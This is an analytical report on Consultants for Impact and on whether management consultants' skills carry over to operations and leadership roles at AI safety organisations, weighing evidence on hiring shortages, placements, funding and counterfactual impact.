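# Moving from management consulting into AI safety operations: Consultants for Impact and the case that the skills transfer

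## What Consultants for Impact does and why it focuses on consultants

Consultants for Impact is a nonprofit that helps management consultants move into careers with more social benefit. It began in 2019 as the Effective Altruism Consulting Network and took its current name in May 2024. Some of the people it advises are drawn to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, or to AI governance, which concerns the laws, standards and institutions around such systems. Organisations in these fields need people to hire and manage their researchers and to run daily operations. Consultants for Impact believes that consultants are unusually well suited to this kind of work. Applied to AI safety, this belief is the transfer argument, which holds that skills learned in management consulting carry over to running and scaling AI safety organisations.

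### Consultants and the jobs they might move into

Management consultants sell advice to other organisations. Northwestern University's *AI Careers in Consulting* lists finance, healthcare, technology and public services among the fields they serve, and describes the work as solving business problems, improving efficiency and helping clients grow. On a typical project, a small team works on a single question for a few weeks or months. Junior members collect data, build financial models and write slides, while senior members deal with the client. The team then splits up and its members join other projects, often in industries new to them. They get a lot of practice at learning an unfamiliar business quickly, but less at dealing with the results of their advice.

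Consultants usually stay in the profession for two to five years, according to an older version of *Consultants for Impact*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Long hours are one reason they leave. Sarah Pomeranz, who leads Consultants for Impact, described strategists working 60 hours a week or more, and members who were burned out when her staff first met them, in CXO Outlook's April 2025 interview *Sarah Pomeranz, CEO, Consultants for Impact*. People who are happy in consulting seldom seek out such an organisation, so the consultants she meets are probably less happy than average. The other reason is that a few years at a well-known firm help consultants get jobs elsewhere. Technology companies, start-ups, private equity and venture capital remain the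 common next steps, according to Management Consulted's *Consultants have found an unlikely new career path* (2026). The company's chief operating officer, Namaan Mian, also sees growing interest in AI safety and governance careers, but calls the evidence anecdotal.

In AI safety hiring, a "generalist" is someone who does non-research work. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the senior roles. A chief operating officer (COO) turns the leadership's decisions into management structures, pay policies and hiring processes. A chief of staff takes over some of an executive's work, a recruiting lead finds candidates and runs hiring rounds, and a programme manager designs and runs programmes such as fellowships and workshops. Other staff or outside firms usually handle specialist functions such as payroll and tax. GovAI's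 *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* gives examples of smaller assignments on the governance side. Past fellows have organised an event series, managed a project on policy engagement, and developed an outreach and brand strategy for an AI safety organisation.

### From volunteer network to talent organisation

A small group of consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and McKinsey started the Consultants for Impact network. According to *CFI*, the network's short account of its origins, they first aimed to introduce fellow consultants to effective altruism and get them to look at data when choosing careers and charities.

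Finding jobs for people was a minor part of the network's plan. *Learnings from scaling the Effective Altruism and Consulting Network*, which members wrote about a year and a half after it started, gives five reasons for approaching consultants: they have access to ministers and chief executives, they earn well and could give more away, their projects shape companies and governments, they think like effective altruists, and they change jobs often. The network hoped that some of those who left consulting would move into high-impact work and that others would bring the ideas of effective altruism to large companies. By then it had over 200 members, with groups inside BCG, McKinsey, Bain, Accenture and d-fine, and one member's giving guide had led to more than €150,000 in donations at BCG alone.

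The founders were consultants who recruited their colleagues, so the choice of consultants came before most of the argument about their skills. They did not start by asking which profession could best fill vacancies in AI safety. The later argument may still be right, but it is an open question whether people from start-ups, the civil service or other nonprofits would do as well or better.

Volunteers ran the network until a grant paid for its first member of staff. *May-August 2021*, a report on awards by the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), lists $120,000 for twelve months' salary. By then, the network's stated goals included helping consultants move into more impactful work, promoting donations, and advising effective altruists on whether to enter consulting. The first full-time team member started in 2022. Pomeranz has led the organisation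 since that year, according to Consulting Magazine's *Sarah Pomeranz, CEO, Consultants for Impact*; before that, she was a strategy consultant at Accenture, where she founded a staff group on high-impact careers and giving.

When it changed its name on 29 May 2024, Consultants For Impact (2024) explained in *EA Consulting Network is now Consultants for Impact* that the new name would give it more independence and a more professional look, and would better reflect the "diverse philosophical frameworks" behind its work, including effective altruism. A commenter with the username JWS read this as a polite way of dropping a toxic brand. JWS wrote that the new website hardly mentioned effective altruism by name, although the movement's influence was still clear from the people, partners and vocabulary on it. JWS stopped short of calling this misleading, since consultants could work out the connection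 with a little searching, but was more worried that only the most committed people would still use the effective altruism label if moderate people and organisations kept dropping it.

The organisation replied that it had changed from a community-building project into a talent organisation, which finds hires for employers and jobs for consultants. It said the new name offered a "broader entry point". It told a second commenter that it hoped to become more pluralistic and was looking at ideas such as flow theory, though it expected to keep agreeing with 80,000 Hours about most causes and careers.

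This is a fair account of what had happened since 2019, but it does not really answer the objection, because an organisation can change its purpose and also want distance from an awkward label. The links remain, and in 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board still listed the organisation's own vacancies under "Building effective altruism". Consultants who come for careers advice should know that its ranking of causes owes a good deal to effective altruism. For AI safety jobs the connection may be an advantage, since many of the employers grew out of the same movement.

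### What it offers

Career conversations are structured one-to-one calls about a person's plans, open to current, former and prospective consultants, and often lead to introductions. By May 2024 the staff had given this kind of support to more than 500 people and made over 1,500 introductions. At weekend retreats, consultants who are actively thinking of leaving hear from people who have already left, work through which causes matter most to them, and draw up a plan. The Job Blast, a mailing sent every two weeks, lists ten vacancies the staff think would suit consultants. The organisation also advises leaders of workplace groups at the big firms, and publishes giving guides and career review templates.

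To refer candidates to employers, Consultants for Impact staff talk to a hiring manager about a role and then introduce the members who seem most likely to fit. By May 2024, they had helped find candidates for more than 70 hiring rounds. The organisation also has a public database, but it warned in a comment on the EA Forum's *Consultants for Impact* that the database shows only a tenth of the people it supports, so hiring managers who only browse the database will miss most of them.

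Consultants for Impact charges neither consultants nor employers. Commercial recruiters usually live on placement fees from employers, which gives them a reason to favour whoever is hiring at the highest salary. Consultants for Impact doesn't have that incentive, but it depends on grants, and a grantmaker will want to see career changes, so its staff have their own reason to encourage people to move.

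AI safety is one of several causes that Consultants for Impact covers. In the CXO Outlook interview, Pomeranz named pandemics, climate change, democracy, extreme poverty and factory farming alongside the risks of AI. The organisation's 2026 profile on the jobs site Idealist mentions former members at the AI company Anthropic and at RAND, a policy research institute, but also at the World Bank, the charity evaluator GiveWell and two animal welfare groups. Totals for the whole organisation therefore can't be used as totals for AI safety.

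### Who funds it, and how large it is

Before 2022 the network received a little over $150,000 in several grants from the Infrastructure Fund and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups. Its main known funder since then has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $34,500 in December 2022, and another of $380,000 followed in May 2023. Both were for general support, which the recipient can spend as it sees fit. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants, one of $1,397,395 over two years for general support and one of $318,000 to pilot a career transition fellowship. Open Philanthropy's four grants total about $2.13 million.

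Open Philanthropy made the 2022 and 2023 grants as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The grants' purpose was therefore narrower than Consultants for Impact's own list of causes. Consultants for Impact would count a consultant's move from McKinsey to an animal charity as a success, but such a move does little to reduce catastrophic risks.

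The two-year grant would have run out around the middle of 2026, when the organisation was hiring. Consultants for Impact's *Operations Director / VP of Operations* offered $125,000 to $150,000 for the organisation's most senior operations post, in a team of five. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Director/ VP of Operations*, the new director would build finance, HR and compliance functions from scratch and lead the organisation's separation from its fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that provides a younger project with legal status and a back office. In 2024 the sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI & Systems Lead/ Director / VP* advertised a second job, building AI-powered systems and automations.

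Two senior vacancies in a team of five suggest new funding, but the latest known grant dates from June 2024. One possible source is the effective giving and careers fund described in Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026). The fund has nearly three times its usual budget for 2026, has invited talent organisations to apply, and is interested in headhunting and in coaching for experienced professionals. The announcement does not mention Consultants for Impact, whose earlier grants came from a different programme.

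The 2026 profile puts the organisation's reach at more than 1,500 consultants. Pomeranz had set a goal of 3,000 for 2025, so the organisation fell well short unless she was counting a looser kind of contact.

### The case for consultants

The 2024 announcement based its case on four premises: employers lack management and operations talent, consulting firms have already screened their staff, turnover supplies people ready to move, and former consultants have done well. These premises concern high-impact work in general, but the argument that consultants' skills transfer to AI safety depends on each of them holding in that field.

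Of the claims Consultants for Impact makes, the shortage of managers holds up best when the argument is limited to AI safety. Consultants for Impact based the claim on conversations with hiring managers at effective altruism organisations of all kinds, and on surveys from 2019 and 2023. Applying it to AI safety requires recent evidence from employers in that field. 80,000 Hours reports such evidence from two surveys, one its own and one by a grantmaker, in which AI safety organisations had most trouble filling posts such as COO, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager. But these organisations want people who have both management experience and what the field calls context, meaning knowledge of AI safety, its organisations and their strategies. Consulting supplies at most one of these, so organisations may still turn away many good managers despite the shortage.

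Consulting firms' screening is weaker evidence for focusing on consultants than it looks. Firms often have more than 100 applicants for each place. They use case interviews, in which applicants reason aloud through a business problem, and sometimes tests of general ability. Recruits are therefore very likely quick and articulate. But this screening helps an AI safety employer only if the qualities it selects for predict success in AI safety jobs, and if it adds information that the employer's own tests do not provide. McKinsey does not check whether recruits understand AI risk or show mission alignment, which means caring about the problem that the AI safety employer exists to solve.

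Turnover produces a steady stream of people looking for their next job. However, the announcement describes candidates keen to move after one or two years, often not long out of university, whereas the posts that AI safety organisations struggle to fill are mostly senior. For turnover to help these organisations, either the leavers would have to be older or the employers would have to want juniors they can train. Enough leavers would also have to prefer AI safety to private equity, even though AI safety usually pays less.

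The number of consultants leaving the industry may also be falling. Pomeranz predicted in 2025 that AI would bring "dramatic headcount reductions" to consulting. *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) reported that PwC's US chief executive said the firm was taking on fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists. If other firms do the same, fewer consultants will leave a few years from now, though in the meantime those worried about their jobs may be more willing to go.

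The remaining evidence is the organisation's track record. The announcement names four former consultants who became senior figures in effective altruism (one of them, Paige Henchen, sat on the organisation's advisory board) and cites 30 or more career changes that the organisation had supported. These cases show that the move is possible. To support the argument that the skills transfer, they would have to include a fair number of people in AI safety operations, with some account of how well they did and how they compare with colleagues who never worked in consulting. They would also need an estimate of what would have happened without the organisation's help, because it gives priority to consultants who are already highly committed to doing good, some of whom would have left for such work anyway.

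## Matching consulting skills to AI safety jobs

Research and policy teams often lack people who can coordinate outside parties, carry out projects, communicate a strategy and lead through change. Pomeranz told CXO Outlook that consultants can supply these skills. She was speaking about high-impact work in general, and in AI safety the fit varies a good deal from job to job.

### Chief operating officer

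A COO helps the other leaders decide on strategy and also puts it into practice. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the job often resembles what strategy consultants do in other industries, which is to work out how an organisation is running and how to improve it. Unlike a consultant, the COO stays to lead the implementation.

Suppose a nonprofit plans to grow from 40 people to 80 in a year, as at least one AI safety nonprofit does. A consultant would know to start by interviewing the staff, finding out where decisions get held up, comparing pay with similar employers, and proposing salary bands and a new layer of managers. A COO has to do all this too, but must then persuade researchers to report to the new managers and explain to someone why their pay will not rise this year. Six months later, when the consultant would be on another project, the COO has to deal with the discovery that two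 of the managers are bad at managing.

The main reason to doubt that a good adviser will make a good operator is that people who seldom deal with the results of their own recommendations get little practice at telling a workable plan from a persuasive one. This is less of a concern with consultants who have spent a year or more on implementation, or who are senior enough to run part of their own firm. A hiring manager can check for this experience by asking what a candidate has run, for how long, and what they had to change afterwards.

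Managing people is a similar case. Consultants who lead projects learn to set goals, check work and give feedback, often under pressure. But their teams break up after a few months, so they rarely have to manage one person through two years of disappointing work, and the firm's HR department handles much of the rest. A team of ten may have no HR department, so the COO might have to write the staff handbook, run the hiring round and book the venue for the retreat. 80,000 Hours wants COOs to enjoy building systems that save staff time, such as a handbook that works as well for 1,000 questions as for ten. Most consultants at large firms have never had to build such systems, though they use them every day.

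### Chief of staff

A chief of staff's work depends on the executive they support. Some sit in on most of the executive's meetings, manage the inbox and help with whatever is most urgent. Others take over one part of the work, such as a hiring round or the chief executive's public communications. In either case, they aim to learn how the executive thinks and would handle a given situation, so that they need less and less supervision.

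Recent vacancies show how senior a chief of staff role can be. In its *Chief of Staff* listing, the Center for AI Safety advertised for a "senior operator" to turn its president's intentions into results across research, publications, public engagement, operations, special projects and federal policy. Another vacancy, on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, offered $148,000 to $205,000 for someone in Washington to advise leaders on strategy and partnerships and help carry out AI policy work. But the listed duties are a better guide to a role than its title. In a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), Mark Aiken said he had seen some chief of staff roles that were quite strategic and others that were essentially administrative assistant jobs.

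Of the four jobs, chief of staff makes the most use of what consultants do every week. They prepare decisions for busy senior people, write documents that someone else will present, and get things done through colleagues who don't report to them. They are also used to other people getting the credit. At first, though, they can't stand in for the executive. A consultant can brief a chief executive on the arguments for and against a partnership without knowing much about AI safety, but a chief of staff may need that knowledge to turn the partnership down when the chief executive is unavailable.

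### Recruiting lead

A recruiting lead manages hiring rounds, but most of the job is building a network in the field, approaching people who aren't looking for work, helping decide what a role requires, and noticing when an otherwise promising candidate would be wrong for it. Good recruiters also refer strong runners-up to other organisations.

Consultants can run a hiring round, which has stages, deadlines and a panel of busy people to coordinate, much like a client project. Many have also interviewed applicants for their own firms. But those firms provide a steady supply of applicants and a standard interview format, while an AI safety recruiter often has to find the applicants and design the test. The recruiter also needs to judge how a candidate's views about AI fit the organisation's mission, and a newcomer has no basis for that. A former consultant is therefore a risky choice to lead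 the recruiting of researchers, but might do well at finding finance or operations staff, because they know professionals outside the field's networks.

### Programme and research managers

Programme managers investigate an idea for a fellowship, event or publication, propose a strategy, decide what would count as success and then carry the project out. Everything before carrying it out is very close to a consulting project. Carrying it out is easier to learn here than in a COO's job, because a fellowship has a start date, an end date and a budget. If the first group of fellows learns little, the manager can change the programme for the next group. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people are interested in the role.

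Research managers support full-time researchers and fellows by planning projects, setting goals, keeping people motivated, helping with logistics and reviewing papers. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, they need some familiarity with the research but often don't have to be great researchers themselves, and project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well, which is encouraging for consultants. But in 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, found that organisations were short of senior researchers who could mentor and supervise junior ones. A former consultant can't take over that supervision, but can save senior researchers time, for example by noticing that a fellow has been stuck for three weeks and getting them to ask for help. Someone who knows the research still has to judge whether the fellow's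 experiment is worth running.

### Hard and soft operations

People who hire for AI safety organisations sometimes divide operations into hard and soft. Hard operations are specialised support functions such as finance, legal work, payroll and HR. Soft operations depend on judgement about the field, and include programme management, talent management and most chief-of-staff work.

Two organisations that train generalists argue that outside experience is usually enough for hard operations. An accountant who has closed the books at a hospital can close them at an AI safety nonprofit, since the rules are much the same. They think soft operations depends less on specialist expertise than on general competence and a well-developed view of the field. Someone running a fellowship has to decide which topics deserve places and which mentors to approach, and may not recognise a good opportunity without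 that view. 80,000 Hours similarly says that the more clearly an employer can define a job, such as building an HR or IT system, the less AI safety knowledge it will usually expect.

Hard operations roles are the most open to outsiders, but they call for specialists such as accountants, lawyers and payroll staff, and a typical strategy consultant has none of those specialisms. Soft operations roles draw on the general abilities consultants have, but employers also want knowledge of AI safety. Consultants who specialised in something like HR, finance or IT systems are probably best placed to move early.

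The two also overlap. Running payroll doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AI, but setting pay policy affects which researchers an organisation can keep. Keeping accounts is hard operations, while deciding how fast to spend the reserves depends partly on how soon the leaders expect powerful AI.

### How much a newcomer needs to know

Several employers interviewed in 2026 thought that, for most generalist jobs, a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. In one case, an organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person learned what they needed within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

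A sceptic who had run a small AI safety group doubted that anyone provides the extensive individual mentoring a newcomer would need to learn strategy quickly. People in the field see the world in very different ways, and a newcomer who has reduced these views to a few bullet points may wrongly believe that they understand them. The sceptic also saw a problem with promotion. An employer who hires someone without a grasp of strategy must either limit how far that person can rise, which may cause resentment, or eventually have someone in a senior post who doesn't understand the organisation's choices. The sceptic accepted, however, that an accountant might be happy to remain an accountant.

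80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want senior staff to know the field already. Senior staff need to understand the reasons for an organisation's decisions, since a team that believes humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity. People also work better, and are happier, in a culture whose aims they share, and busy colleagues have little time to teach newcomers.

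These arguments matter much more for some jobs than for others. For payroll or bookkeeping, hardly any of them matter, and a few weeks of preparation should be plenty. For a chief of staff who speaks on the chief executive's behalf, the need to understand decisions is decisive, and a month of reading won't provide that understanding. A COO falls in between. Designing a budget around the possibility of powerful AI within a few years takes knowledge of the field, but a COO with a well-informed chief executive can ask what to assume and then budget well. Lacking that knowledge is riskier when the founders want the COO to take over strategy entirely.

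For a recruiting lead, much of the missing knowledge is about who is good, who gets on with whom and who might be ready to move. Learning this takes months of meetings, however fast someone reads. How much programme managers need to know about the research depends on the programme. Someone organising a conference can rely on a committee to choose the speakers, while someone selecting fellows needs to follow the research at least roughly. The worry about promotion applies most to programme managers, because small organisations often hope they will later become directors.

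Employers have little time to teach new hires, but they have to weigh that against what they lose by leaving a post empty. If a search would take six months, spending a month training a capable manager may be the better choice. Some organisations already build training into the first weeks of a job, with reading groups, conferences and internal mentors.

The two sides may also mean different things by "enough". A few weeks is enough to learn the vocabulary, the main arguments and the names of the organisations, but not to predict how a particular director would weigh two risks against each other. No one has systematically compared how well-informed and less well-informed hires perform in the same job, so employers rely on their own experience, and often on one or two people they remember well.

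How much knowledge a job requires also depends on the employer. 80,000 Hours contrasts MIRI, a research institute whose detailed view of AI risk shapes all its work, with CSET, a policy research centre that covers many areas and has less of a house view. A consultant new to AI risk would probably find it easier to start somewhere like CSET.

### Caring about the mission, and fitting in

Someone can know a field well without showing any mission alignment. A commenter on Marais's post described their own job, which was unrelated to AI. They knew the product, its purpose and everyone involved, but didn't think much of it and would probably leave for something better. Conversely, a consultant may be worried enough about AI to take a large pay cut but unable to describe the main research approaches.

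An interviewer who hears a vague answer about AI risk can easily mistake ignorance for indifference. Employers also disagree about whether to put commitment or skill first. Some want commitment above all and are willing to teach the rest. Others think that anyone who applies at the salaries on offer has already shown some commitment, so they look first for skill. Their argument works quite well for a partner who would give up a large income, but less well for a junior consultant who fears losing their job and is applying everywhere.

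Consultants who care about AI safety and have read about it can still struggle with the culture. Many AI safety organisations expect staff to set out their reasoning in full, put probabilities on their claims and say what would change their minds. Consultants do reason analytically, but they learn to lead with the answer and to sound sure of it, because clients pay for a recommendation. In an AI safety organisation, a memo written that way may look like salesmanship. Consultants can learn to write "about 60 per cent likely" and to list the weak points first, and should do so before they first apply. Employers should say what they mean by cultural fit, because the phrase can refer to a real difference in working habits but also to discomfort with someone who is older or who might challenge the founders.

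### Rivals with more relevant experience

Even where consulting skills carry over, other candidates may have better ones. One recruiter, who had done more hiring than the other employers interviewed in 2026, judged nonprofit experience to be the best sign in an operations candidate, ahead of general professional experience and AI safety experience. Nonprofits have to comply with charity rules, plan around grants that may not be renewed, and assess their performance without a profit figure. Consultants who have advised nonprofits know about these problems, though few have had to meet a payroll while waiting for a grant.

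80,000 Hours puts work at a fast-growing start-up or nonprofit first in its list of useful experience. Its ideal candidate has led operations while the staff grew from a handful to 30 or more, or from 30 to over 100. Senior roles in strategy consulting, technology, recruiting and other nonprofits come next, and they count for more if the person worked in small teams or ran their own programmes. Most consultants who leave after two to five years are too junior for this second category.

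Consultants also compete with internal candidates, because many employers have trained and promoted their junior staff instead of hiring managers from outside. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the leaders on strategy.

### If AI does the junior consultant's work

Pomeranz bases her forecast of job cuts in consulting on AI's abilities. She told CXO Outlook that AI could produce in minutes the recommendations, financial models and analyses that used to take teams weeks, and that the traditional model, with its large numbers of junior staff making slides, was "potentially obsolete". She expected the remaining work to go to a few senior people who could direct the AI and interpret its results. Pomeranz runs an organisation that helps people leave consulting, so the forecast suits her. But if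 she is right, part of the case for hiring consultants is also weaker, because an AI safety organisation can use the same tools and has less reason to hire someone for their spreadsheet skills.

The skills that keep their value are mostly those involving other people, such as getting a reluctant group to agree on a plan, noticing that a project is in trouble, or telling a director something unwelcome. Deciding which question to analyse also keeps its value. 80,000 Hours expects growing demand for experienced managers who can check AI-generated work, teach others to use the tools, and coordinate teams of people and AIs. MATS similarly concluded from its interviews that automation was raising the standard for what people have to contribute.

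Consultants tend to learn these skills late. A second-year consultant has spent most of their time on analysis, the part of the job AI does best, and has watched a partner handle the difficult meetings. Their training still has value, because people who have built many financial models are quicker to spot a bad one. But it gives them less of an advantage over other bright graduates than it did a few years ago.

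### Two consultants, two jobs

Two hypothetical consultants are worried about AI and have taken an introductory course. The younger has four years' experience, has led parts of projects and has managed two analysts for a few months at a time. The older has twelve years' experience, runs several project teams at once and, for three years, has also been responsible for appraisals, pay and hiring in a group of 25. One vacancy is for a programme manager to run a three-month fellowship. The other is for a COO at a nonprofit growing from 40 people to 80.

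The younger consultant is a good candidate to run the fellowship. They can plan it, keep to the budget and deal with the mentors. If a researcher helps to choose the fellows, the consultant's limited knowledge of the field won't do much harm in the first year. They aren't ready to be the COO because they lack experience of being responsible for people over several years, and more reading about AI safety wouldn't change that.

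The older consultant could also run the fellowship, but the job would use little of what makes them valuable and perhaps pay a fraction of what they earn now. It might still be worth doing for a year to learn the field, if both sides are open about that. They are a serious candidate for the COO post, mainly because they spent three years looking after the group of 25. Their case would be much weaker if they had spent that time winning clients. Ben West, who hires generalists, commented under Marais's post that the word "senior" suggests years of experience, whereas he wants skill.

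Even so, the nonprofit should prefer someone who has already taken a small organisation from 40 people to 80 and knows the field equally well. If no such person applies, the choice may be between the older consultant and a programme manager on staff who understands the strategy but has never managed more than three people. The consultant is probably the better choice if the chief executive keeps control of strategy and needs someone to build the organisation, and the programme manager if the chief executive wants a deputy who can make strategic decisions from the first month.

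## Judging the evidence that the skills transfer

The advice to that nonprofit is based on reasoning about what the job requires. The argument that the skills transfer also needs evidence that AI safety employers lack such staff, that consultants get the jobs, and that they do them well. There is a fair amount of evidence about the shortage, much less about hiring, and almost none about performance.

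### Do employers lack these staff?

The two surveys behind 80,000 Hours' account of the shortage are hard to assess because 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many organisations replied or how the questions were worded. It lists the roles that organisations "most struggled to fill", which suggests a ranking, and every ranking has a top role, even where hiring is going well. The number of months each post stayed empty would be a better guide to how serious the problem is. Two different bodies got much the same answer, which adds some support, though they may have asked many of the same organisations.

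Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. The review found that operations roles were among the hardest to fill, with heads of operations and chiefs of staff especially scarce. Candidates are mostly "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", while employers usually want someone both experienced and committed. A consultant with twelve years' experience who is seriously worried about AI would be both. However, the finding about senior operators rests largely on unpublished data and interviews, including five that Żurek conducted. Żurek was also new to the field, and warns that a few organisations publish most of the material about it. The review found only anecdotes about the supply of leaders. A shortage of leaders can be invisible from outside, because a researcher may take over a vacant role out of duty.

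Job advertisements show which skills employers want, but not which ones they fail to find. One analysis covered 3,654 AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026, using the board's own tags for the main skills each job required. Research was the most common, at 43% of postings. Operations was tagged in 19%, or perhaps 15% without the strategy jobs that the board used to count under operations, and management in 14%. But among the 349 leadership posts, 52% required management, 36% operations, 27% strategy and under 9% research.

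These tags closely resemble the skills on a consultant's CV, which is encouraging. But the "management" tag doesn't distinguish leading a client project from being responsible for 80 people. Organisations also fill some senior jobs without advertising them, so the analysis probably misses many. The number of openings at any one time is modest. In 2025, a job-seeker with an operations background searched four lists, including the Consultants for Impact mailing, and counted 25 relevant AI safety vacancies in about five weeks.

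Two organisations that train generalists describe a much more severe shortage. They estimate that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five come from people who meet the core requirements of strong mission alignment, meaningful context and general competence. The estimate draws on their own hiring, anecdotes from organisations they know, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They published it when announcing a new training residency for generalists, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

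If these figures are roughly right, employers do have a shortage. A search that finds two suitable people can easily end without a hire if one takes another job and the other interviews badly. But the same figures are evidence that the skills don't transfer easily, because these vacancies would be easy to fill if business skills were enough. When 300 people apply and three are suitable, it is hard to believe that the other 297 all lacked general competence. Some must have been capable people from business, very likely including consultants, whom the employer rejected for lack of context or commitment.

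How discouraging this is for a consultant depends on why people fail, which the two organisations don't break down. Someone who lacks only context can learn it. The estimate also counts people who satisfy employers, and employers may be misjudging who could do the job. Employers interviewed in 2026 said AI had made applying so easy that the number of applications no longer showed how many people were really interested.

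The interviewers were themselves trying to move into AI safety as generalists. They approached about 20 organisations, heard back from twelve, and completed seven interviews, including one follow-up with an earlier interviewee. They also received one written reply, so their findings rest on about seven people. Most worked in governance or in field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety, training them and connecting them with employers. All held senior posts, in areas such as operations, finance and hiring. The interviewers asked them how they found generalists, how they judged fit, which roles were hardest to fill, and whether the whole field had a shortage. They then sorted the answers by theme, using AI for a first pass and checking its work by hand.

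The answers were mixed. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half the roles they handled in a year were in or close to AI safety operations. Several people said open hiring rounds had brought in few applications, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds that the training organisations describe. The leader of a small, established research organisation did not count hiring generalists among its main problems. It had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral. Both experiences could be typical, because an organisation with good contacts can fill a single vacancy through them, while a fast-growing one can run out of people to ask.

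The interviewees agreed most on the field's lack of senior people who know how businesses and governments work. This favours civil servants and charity managers as much as experienced consultants. Someone who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to hear about the shortage, because the bootcamp already had a fairly large number of experienced professionals, many of them interested in AI safety. Perhaps the people exist, but employers don't meet them or don't recognise them as suitable.

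The interviewers call their findings directional and admit that they were inclined to see a gap. They had started with the idea of a fellowship for generalists. One of them had also received support from Consultants for Impact, which advised the pair on their methods, and Żurek thanks both interviewers for feedback on the review. Much of the writing on the shortage therefore comes from a small circle of people who read and help one another, so it would be a mistake to count each post as separate confirmation.

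One critic of the interview study suggested that looking at how much organisations spend on these roles might reveal more than asking them about their problems. That seems right, since an organisation that leaves a post empty for a year without raising the salary may not need it filled as badly as its director says. The shortage of senior generalists is probably real, given how many employers report it, but nobody has measured its size.

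### Do consultants get the jobs?

In its 2024 announcement, Consultants For Impact said it had advised more than 500 consultants, supported 30 career moves and helped find candidates for 70 hiring rounds. An automated summary under the announcement incorrectly described the 70 hiring rounds as 70 jobs filled, but an employer may not hire any of the candidates suggested to them. Even if each of the 30 moves had come from a different round, consultants would have been hired in fewer than half of the rounds.

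Thirty moves among 500 people is 6%, but that figure is a poor measure of success. Some of the 500 may have had their first call only weeks before the count. Others were still prospective consultants, and some probably decided to stay where they were, which may have been the right choice. Both numbers are also minimums, so the true percentage could be higher or lower.

The cost per move is just as rough. The organisation's known grants up to May 2023 total $564,500, or about $18,800 for each of the 30 moves if those grants were the whole cost. The real cost could be higher, because the figure for the early grants is a minimum, other donors may have contributed, and volunteers did a lot of unpaid work. It could be lower, because some of the money paid for other activities, such as promoting donations, and some may have been unspent when the organisation counted the moves.

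For AI safety, the bigger problem is that nobody outside the organisation knows how many of the 30 went into that field. If six did, a donor who cared only about AI safety and divided the whole cost among those six would get about $94,000 per person. If three of the six would have moved without help, the cost per additional person would be about $188,000. These shares are invented, but plausible assumptions can easily make the cost ten times as high as the average across all 30.

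The organisation's examples don't establish that consulting skills transfer to AI safety operations. The announcement names four former consultants but doesn't mention whether any of them works in AI safety. The organisation's Idealist profile lists Anthropic and RAND, which both work on AI, among the consultants' employers, but doesn't mention what jobs they took there.

Consultants for Impact's newer figure of 1,500 counts the consultants it has reached, not the results. In July 2026, the EA Forum's entry *Consultants for Impact* still gave the old count of 30 moves. The organisation has presumably supported more moves since that count, so dividing 30 by 1,500 to get 2% would probably understate its results.

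The career transition fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded also appears to have no published results. Longterm Wiki's *Consultants for Impact — Career Transition Fellowship* lists the grant but no outcomes. One example of such a scheme is the fellowship cFactual runs with Consultants for Impact, though it may not be the one the grant funded. Fellows spend 70–90% of their time on client work and internal projects, and the rest on training and career planning. Results from a scheme like this would be better evidence than a count of calls, because someone would have watched the consultants work.

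High Impact Professionals, a similar nonprofit for experienced people from any industry, estimates that it supported more than 50 career moves in 2025, while Consultants for Impact took about five years to reach 30. These figures don't show that consultants are harder to place, because each organisation decides for itself what counts as a supported move. Both also include moves into causes other than AI safety.

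As a funder, Coefficient Giving has had the same difficulty. It judged many of the careers programmes that applied to it in 2026 by how many high-impact moves they could produce for their budget. But according to its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), applicants tracked their results in very different ways, and it is now considering clearer standards. Earlier that year, in *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026), it described this kind of work as harder to evaluate than its other grants, partly because the effects of a career change can take years to understand.

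### What would have happened without the help?

A count of career moves includes people who would have moved anyway. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Consultants for Impact has published no estimate of either. Evidence of a shortage helps its case, because the field may gain a great deal when a consultant is the only suitable candidate but gains very little when the employer has twenty good ones.

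Consultants for Impact is not unusual in this. Thomas-Walters audited 17 other AI safety talent programmes, most of them for researchers, and none had published a comparison of participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. At MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would often have found their own way into the field. The same may be true of the highly committed consultants whom Consultants for Impact favours.

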